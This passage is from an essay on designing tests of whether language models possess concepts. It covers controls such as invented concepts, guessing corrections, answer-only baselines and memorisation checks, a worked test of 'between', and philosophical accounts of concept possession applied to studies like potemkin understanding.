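
The calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, is

(85 − 40) − (12 − 10) = 43 points

So the easier test alone doesn't explain 43 of the 45 points. If the score on the invented concept had risen from 10% to 50%, only 5 points would be left unexplained, and most of the improvement could have come from a giveaway.

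The invented concept also lets us estimate g. The model can't have this concept, so c is zero and its scores of 10% and 12% reflect guessing and clues. Correcting the scores on the real concept gives (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.33 for the original test and (0.85 − 0.12)/0.88 = 0.83 for the easier one. If the items for the real and invented concepts are equally easy to guess, the model has the real concept with a probability of at least 0.83.

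The invented items must match the real ones in format, length and number of options, and their wrong answers must be just as tempting. The form of help also matters, because a first letter, for instance, could narrow a search among real words without leading to an invented one.

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) made a large comparison of this sort. They used facts from Wikidata, a public database, to produce two sets of documents with the same structure. One set described real people and places, and the other gave them new names. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They then wrote 1,200 matched pairs of questions that required several facts, such as who gave his name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born.

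Without documents, six models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real questions and almost zero on the invented ones. A single search for documents raised both scores but widened the gap between them by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively. When the researchers supplied the right documents among some irrelevant ones, the models did at least as well on the invented questions as on the real ones.

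Supplying the documents gives the answers away in a test of stored facts, because a model can find answers it never knew, but it is fair in a test of reasoning, because it removes the need to recall facts. The meaning of a gain on the invented version therefore depends on what the test is supposed to measure. The search system also found the right documents less often for the invented names, so part of the remaining gap came from the search and not from what the models knew.

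Researchers also need to test the difference between the two changes directly. Finding that only one change is statistically significant isn't enough. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that a new prompt improved how well two models matched people's survey answers, by 0.014 for Claude and 0.080 for GPT, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The 95% interval for the difference between these gains ran from 0.172 in GPT's favour to 0.045 in Claude's, so the models may have benefited equally even though GPT's measured gain was much larger. The same caution applies when comparing changes on a real and an invented concept. Publishing all four scores, as in the table above, also shows whether the difference came from a gain on the real concept or a loss on the invented one.

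### Known strengths and known gaps

An easier test may still contain auxiliary demands. Testers can check by using the same format for a concept that the model has already shown it understands on many other kinds of test. If it scores only 60% on those items, the format is still causing failures, and a low score on the target concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't understand it. If it scores 98%, d is probably high for the target concept too, provided that the two sets of items make the same demands.

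The opposite check is to give the easier test to a model that lacks the concept, which should fail. Such models are hard to find because developers train most models on vast amounts of modern text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on text from before 1913. If that model passes an easier test of the concept of penicillin, discovered in 1928, the test probably gives the answer away.

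If the model fails, it may be weak or may struggle with modern wording. To rule out these causes, the tester should also give it the same test on something it could have read about, such as the telephone. Luo and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,344 historical events to check both the model's ability and whether later knowledge had slipped into its training text. *Chronologic* (2026) found that models trained on modern text can have the reverse problem. When researchers scored long answers by probability, these models could do worse than chance on questions about the past, because they gave modern-sounding answers a higher probability than authentic ones.

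### Retries and guessing

A model will get some failed questions right on a second attempt even if the test stays the same. To control for this, testers should repeat the original version as many times as the easier one, as in the first-letter experiments. They should also repeat the questions the model passed, since it may fail some of those the second time.

Changing the format can also change how often a model can guess correctly, so both scores need the earlier correction for guessing. For example, a rise from 30% on open questions to 65% on yes-or-no questions is no gain, because the corrected yes-or-no score is (65 − 50)/50, which is also 30%.

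Scores close to the guessing rate also make comparisons uninformative. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes a task on which a Qwen model scored 54%, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers planned to disable parts of the model and measure how far its score fell, but the score could hardly fall. They treated Qwen's result as uninterpretable and kept the result for a Gemma model, which had started at 69%.

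### Removing the question

Answer options can contain clues, as the experiments with MMLU-Pro showed, so testers should also run a multiple-choice test without its questions. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks. All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a science benchmark.

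One question was about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three items belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the right answer.

But some models succeeded without the question by working out what it must have been and then answering it, rather than by using a shallow clue. When models that tried this on ARC chose the right option, they had guessed the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues rely on the models' written reasoning, which may not show how the models really chose. Still, a high score without the question is a reason to inspect the items, but doesn't by itself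 show that they are useless.

Testers can also withhold the answer options until the model has finished reasoning. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance without options as long as the options were withheld in this way.

Worked examples need their own controls. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) compared prompts containing the records and outcomes of similar patients with prompts containing random patients, no examples, or the same similar patients with shuffled outcomes. If shuffling the outcomes makes no difference, the model isn't learning from the link between patients and their outcomes. In a concept test, shuffling the answers to the worked examples shows whether a gain depends on those answers or just on seeing the format.

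### New items and memorised ones

A model may also pass because it has seen the questions before. Bean and colleagues advise testers to keep some questions private, or to have a program generate new ones. If the model does much worse on new questions, it may have memorised the old ones, or the new ones may be harder.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) separates these explanations by comparing two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, on the same sentences from novels. It compares how well each family predicts a sentence and how often that family's training data contained it. A sentence that is hard in itself should be hard for both families. If memorisation matters, the family whose training data contained a sentence more often should predict it better. The researchers compare each sentence only with others from the same novel, because one family may be better at predicting a particular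 author's style.

### A worked test of "between"

Suppose a researcher is testing whether a model has the concept of "between" for places along a straight road. A place is between two others if it lies on the stretch of road that joins them. This definition leaves out other senses of the word, as in "an agreement between friends". It also implies that the order of the two endpoints doesn't matter and that a place can be between two others without being next to either.

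The original question might be:

"The bakery is 300 metres east of the station, and the school is 500 metres west of the bakery. The library is 100 metres east of the station, and the museum is 100 metres east of the bakery. List the places between the school and the bakery in alphabetical order, as JSON."

The answer is the library and the station. To find it, the model must calculate the positions, check every place, sort the names and write JSON. The researcher can remove these demands separately and then together:

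| Version | Change | Demand removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accept an ordinary sentence with the names in any order | Sorting and formatting |
| B | Give each place's distance from the western end of the road | Calculating positions |
| C | Ask about one place at a time, with a yes-or-no answer | Finding every place |
| D | Make all three changes | All of the above |
| E | Give the distances and compare the probabilities of two statements | Answering a question, as well as all of the above |

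Comparing A, B and C with the original shows how much each demand lowers the score. Version D is necessary because a model may fail if even one demand remains. In version E, the two statements could be "The library is between the school and the bakery" and "The school is between the library and the bakery". They contain the same words, and each is true in half of the layouts, so a general preference for one statement can't raise the score.

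Some of these changes could introduce clues. If version B lists the places from west to east, the right answers appear between the two endpoints in the text, and a model could copy them. The researcher should therefore shuffle the list. A simple program that answers "yes" whenever a name appears between the other two in the text should then score about 50% on version D, if half the correct answers are "yes".

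The researcher then adds the controls. Every question uses a newly generated layout, and the model attempts the original version as often as the easier ones. The researcher also asks version D's questions without the distances, which should bring the score down to 50%. To check that the model can handle the format, the researcher asks whether one place is east of another, a relation the model has already mastered.

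If the model still fails, it may need worked examples to understand the task, but the examples might also teach it what "between" means. The researcher can check this with an invented relation, "dax", which means "nearer to the first place than to the second", without telling the model the definition. The questions should be balanced so that a model that takes "dax" to mean "between" is right half the time. Suppose worked examples raise the score on "between" from 50% to 90%. If matching examples raise the score on "dax" from 50% to only 54%, the gain on "between" is 36 points larger, and the examples probably clarified the task. If the score on "dax" rises to 88%, the gains differ by only 2 points, and the examples may have taught the model both relations.

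Before running the test, the researcher writes down how to interpret each result. With 1,600 questions, a model that guesses blindly will score between 47.5% and 52.5% about 95% of the time, which is precise enough to rule out a true score of 55% or more in nearly all such cases. The rules for version D could be:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Below 95% on "east of" | None, because an auxiliary demand remains |
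| Clearly above 50% on "between" without the distances | None, because the questions contain clues |
| Passes both checks and scores above 55% on "between" | The model has at least part of the concept |
| Passes both checks, with a 95% interval for "between" that includes 50% and stays below 55% | Evidence of absence |
| Passes both checks but scores far below 50% on "between" | The model is following a different rule |

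The researcher would count the concept as absent only if version E gave the same result and neither thinking nor worked examples helped. If worked examples also helped with "dax", the question would stay open. Setting these conditions in advance prevents the researcher from explaining away a failure by naming a new demand afterwards, or from stopping at the first version the model fails.

The researcher should also score each kind of layout separately. Suppose that the place is next to both endpoints in half of the questions whose answer is "yes", and next to neither in the other half. A model that takes "between" to mean "next to both" will get the first half right, along with every question whose answer is "no". It will score 75% overall, well above the threshold, despite failing every "yes" question where the place is next to neither endpoint.

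## Whether a concept can be separated from its use

The methods so far treat a concept as separate from the skills needed to show it, so that testers can remove the skills and see whether the concept remains. Some philosophers would reject this separation. If having a concept just means being able to pick out examples, draw inferences and use the word correctly, removing those skills could remove the concept too. For instance, version D of the "between" test no longer requires the model to find every place between two others, but a critic could say that finding such places is much of what it means to understand "between".

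In the earlier formula, failing at a skill that is part of the concept would lower c (the chance that the concept is present), not d (the chance of meeting the auxiliary demands).

### What philosophers mean by having a concept

The view that concepts are abilities comes mainly from Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to count in twos and makes no mistakes up to 1,000. He then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and thinks he is going on in the same way. His understanding shows in how he uses the rule. Finding the right formula in his head wouldn't show that he had understood, because he could misapply the formula too.

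In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. A person can recite the rules of chess and play badly, or play well without being able to state the rules. Ryle also pointed out that one bull's-eye doesn't make someone a good shot, so we look at the next few shots too. People also keep abilities they can't use at the moment, as a swimmer does on dry land. The ability view is therefore compatible with auxiliary demands. Success across many other uses is evidence that a system has a concept even if it fails some tasks, and a failure is evidence against this when no obstacle explains it.

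Jerry Fodor rejected this view because he thought having a concept was different from using it. In *Concepts* (1998), he argued that a concept is a mental representation, a kind of inner symbol that combines with others to form thoughts. A symbol means "dog" because of a lawful connection between it and dogs. A thinker may use the symbol to tell dogs from wolves, but this also takes good eyesight and enough light. A model could therefore fail many sorting tests and still have the concept. Evidence that it had the concept would be an internal state that responds to dogs however they are presented and plays a part in the model's reasoning about them. Researchers can look for such a state with probes and interventions, but behaviour alone could never show that it was absent.

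Language models have weakened some of Fodor's other claims. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that these models prove a system can learn to reason in a natural language without already having an inner language, a possibility he had dismissed. His account of concepts could still be right, because a model might form its inner symbols during training.

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke tried to specify which uses matter by giving concepts possession conditions, which state what a thinker must do to have them. To have the concept "and", a thinker must find it compelling, without further argument, to infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and to infer each of those from "it is cold and wet". On this account, a model that reliably draws these inferences could have the concept even if it fails long logic puzzles, but a model that fails to draw them in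 every format would lack it. Timothy Williamson objected that no single inference is required. The logician Vann McGee, for example, rejected a standard rule for "if" on theoretical grounds but plainly understood the word.

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed a requirement for all concepts, called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that Anna is happy and that Ben is tall must also be able to think that Anna is tall and that Ben is happy. On this view, a model shows that it has a concept by using it correctly in new combinations. If a model knows what beads and strings are, but can apply "between" to shops on a road and not to beads on a string, it may only have learned something about shops. The reversal curse is mainly a failure of recall, although it looks like a violation of the constraint. Models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so they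 can form the reversed thought.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Models often resemble Ryle's poor chess player. *CORE* (2025) reports that models that failed a maths exercise could usually still describe the concept behind it correctly. The best-known study of this pattern, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), names it after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

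Their theory begins with an interpretation of a concept, a function f that labels every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. The theory assumes that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If H is the set of interpretations that people could have, a keystone is a minimal set of questions S that rules out all the wrong ones:

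if f is in H and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it gets every question in a keystone right but differs from f\*, the correct interpretation of the concept, on some other question. Exams designed for people are therefore valid tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used the definition of each concept as its keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then asked the models to classify examples, to generate examples that met certain constraints, and to edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. These are the shares of wrong answers for concepts that a model had defined correctly:

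| Task | Average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Generate | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit | 40% | 29% | 52% |

In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification rates so that guessing would score 1, which makes their published rates twice those in the table. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, says this scaling makes the results harder to interpret. The post halves the rates for all three tasks, but the researchers had doubled only the classification rates, so its 20% figures for generating and editing are too low.

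The post's other criticisms are stronger. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. The study also has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors they believe no one who understood the concept would make, but they don't measure how often people fail the same questions.

Many of the tasks also had auxiliary demands. To write a haiku, a model must count syllables, and to write a rhyme, it must know how words sound, even though it receives text as tokens. A model that knows the rule but miscounts has made a slip, not the fixed misinterpretation that the theory describes.

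The researchers tried crediting a model with a concept only if it could both define the concept and classify examples correctly, and found that this helped only modestly. However, they then counted the concept as understood only if the model answered all ten further questions correctly. A model with a 90% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would do this for about 35% of concepts.

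They also had models produce examples and non-examples of a concept and then judge them in a new conversation. On average, models misjudged 11% of their own examples. GPT-4o misjudged 32%, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason, misjudged fewer than 2%.

In another automated test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered the new questions and graded their own answers. Their grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also approve its own wrong answers. But arithmetic mistakes can cause disagreements too, so the figure is a lower bound on errors of any kind.

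### Producing an answer and judging it

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) had earlier proposed the opposite pattern, that models can produce work they don't understand, whereas people usually need to understand something before they can produce it. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing the right answer from a list. GPT-4's accuracy at choosing between summaries of news articles fell from 100% when the alternatives were obviously wrong to 19% when they were subtly wrong.

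The two scores measure different things, however. Any suitable written answer could pass, while the multiple-choice test accepted only one option. The researchers also asked models questions about texts the models had written. They didn't test people on questions about their own writing, but assumed they would do nearly perfectly.

A model may also produce and judge answers differently for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that a model may prefer some answers when it writes but accept many more when it judges. A model asked to name a fruit might nearly always say "apple" and still recognise a quince as a fruit. *The Future of Facts* (2026) links models' acceptance of false statements, such as "The capital of France is London", to their tendency to agree with users.

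Sometimes a model fails to spot an error because it knows the concept well. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to reject definitions with an essential part missing. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted an incomplete definition of demand paging, a way of managing computer memory. In its reasoning, it described pages as loaded "into main memory only when they are referenced", which restored the missing part. Both reasoning models accepted 78 altered definitions that at least one model without reasoning rejected. A tester who looked only at the verdicts would conclude that the reasoning models knew less about those terms.

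Consistency doesn't prove understanding. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models on 491 concepts by having them produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 for a single valid example and 0.60 for a list of true examples. The more consistent models also repeated more medical mistakes from a set that doctors had confirmed, though within one model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. A model that applies the same wrong rule when writing and judging is perfectly consistent, and so is one that approves everything. Mancoridis and Hitzig say more work is needed to separate consistency from a habit of agreeing.

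*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) extended the potemkin test to grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had to use each puzzle's rule in five ways: write a program for it, classify grids, create a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from the result. On 400 public puzzles, the models solved 63–89% in the usual way but passed all five tests for only 21–58%.

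Part of this drop occurs because passing five tests is harder than passing one. To allow for this, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed all five tests. Giving each of the five tests once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving a single test five times did so in 20.2%. When they left out the test of creating examples, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of the inconsistency therefore appears even when the same test is repeated, which suggests that GPT-5.4 applied these rules unreliably, not that it could use them in some ways but not others.

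Beger and colleagues also looked at cases where a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test. The program and the answer agreed only 21.1% of the time, which they see as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But low agreement is inevitable in these cases, because a correct program should almost never agree with a wrong answer. A better measure would be how often models with a correct program fail the other tests.

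### Whether a model would succeed if it tried

Philosophers often explain abilities in terms of what someone would do if they tried. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts this idea to models. On this account, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, such as a prompt and a way of sampling answers, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries".

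On one account, a model counts as trying to do a task if that is the best explanation of its output. This doesn't assume that models have intentions. A proposed test is to check whether the output changes when a relevant part of the question changes and stays the same when an irrelevant part changes. A model that is trying to add 23 and 34 should give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the prompt says "Whatever I ask, output 57", the model may give the right sum without trying to add.

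To apply the account, testers choose many questions and several sets of conditions, discard the answers on which the model wasn't trying, and see whether it reliably gets the rest right under any of those sets of conditions. A model that does the 1-back task when the tester wants the 2-back task hasn't tried the 2-back task, so its errors don't count. The account also explains why worked examples can help by leading a model to try the right task, while written reasoning helps by making it more likely to succeed when it tries.

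In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B what characters in short stories know and what they will do. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed packet without knowing that the food inside is mouldy. The model correctly identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time, although each question had just two options.

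Guessing would score about 50%, so the model was probably doing something else, such as predicting what a person who knew about the mould would do. A tester could check this by changing whether the shopper knows about the mould, which should change the prediction, and then changing her name, which should have no effect. If the model failed this check, Harding and Sharadin would discard its answers and look for better conditions.

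Saxena and colleagues tried several sets of conditions. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score for predicting behaviour to 63.2%, and adding a little training on an answered question raised it to 69.7%. Neither score is reliable success on a two-option test, so these experiments don't establish that the model can predict behaviour from beliefs. They don't rule it out either, because the account requires only one working set of conditions, and a better prompt may exist. Putting an answered question in the prompt raised the behaviour score to 66.0%, but lowered the score for judging whether a character's behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had helped the model use what characters know, both scores should have risen.

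The account has a more basic difficulty with concepts. A model that doesn't know what a belief is can't try to predict behaviour from beliefs, so discarding the answers on which it didn't try could also discard the evidence that it lacks the concept. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by asking testers to decide in advance what counts as trying, and to be cautious about a capability that a model tries to use on only a narrow range of questions.

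### Strategies unlike human ones

A model may also succeed reliably by a method that people don't use. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss such a success. They argue that a model with an unfamiliar but general algorithm for addition is competent at addition and might be better at it than people.

They consider the objection that human thought should be the standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and because models learn from human text. They reply that researchers can use human abilities to decide what to look for first, but shouldn't treat them as requirements. If the definition of a competence required a brain, models would automatically lack it, and no experiment could bear on the question.

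A better argument for the human standard is about results rather than methods. A concept has to extend to new cases, and a model that extends it differently from people may have a different concept that happens to give the right answers on the test, as with the unintended rules for ConceptARC puzzles. Rejecting those rules isn't chauvinism. Millière and Rathkopf require a competent strategy to be general and flexible, so they would reject the rules too.

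The remaining dispute is over which new cases a model has to get right. The right answer to a sum doesn't depend on what people say, so a model can understand addition without sharing their mistakes. But what counts as rude depends largely on how people use the word. If a model draws the line between rude and polite remarks in a very different place from people, it doesn't have our concept of rudeness, however consistent it is. Many concepts fall between these two, including those in grid puzzles, where several rules can fit the same examples and the designer chose one of them.

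### Where to draw the line

In all of the philosophers' accounts, the concept "haiku" excludes auxiliary demands such as matching an option to a letter, writing JSON or finishing within a token limit. It also excludes recalling the word "haiku", since a person can recognise the form and forget its name.

Other skills are strong candidates for being part of a concept, including telling clear examples from clear non-examples in at least one format, drawing the most basic inferences, and applying the concept to new subjects. If a model fails at all of these after testers have removed the other obstacles, only Fodor's account gives much reason to keep looking for the concept, and the evidence would have to come from inside the model.

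Testers have to decide how to treat skills that fall between these groups. Counting syllables is a separate skill from knowing that a haiku needs 5, 7 and 5 of them, but nobody can identify a haiku by ear without it. A tester can supply the syllable counts to find out whether the model knows the rule, or withhold them to find out whether it can recognise a haiku unaided. Defining a concept in words is another such skill. Ryle considers it optional, but a teacher may reasonably require it.

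Part of the difficulty comes from asking whether a model has a concept at all. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) criticises Fodor for treating having a concept as all or nothing, and *Understanding Large Language Models* similarly criticises people who conclude from failures on particular tasks that models lack a whole capability. Reporting a separate score for each use of a concept avoids having to answer yes or no. But anyone who combines the scores, or treats one of them as the test of the concept, still has to decide which uses count towards having it.

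Which of Llama's scores on beliefs to use depends on whether knowing that people act on their beliefs is part of understanding what a belief is. Someone who needs a reminder of this in every story arguably hasn't fully grasped the concept. A tester who takes that view should use the score without the reminder, 28.9%, because the reminder supplies part of the concept. The score with the reminder, 63.2%, is the one to use if the tester only wants to know whether the model can connect a stated belief with an action.
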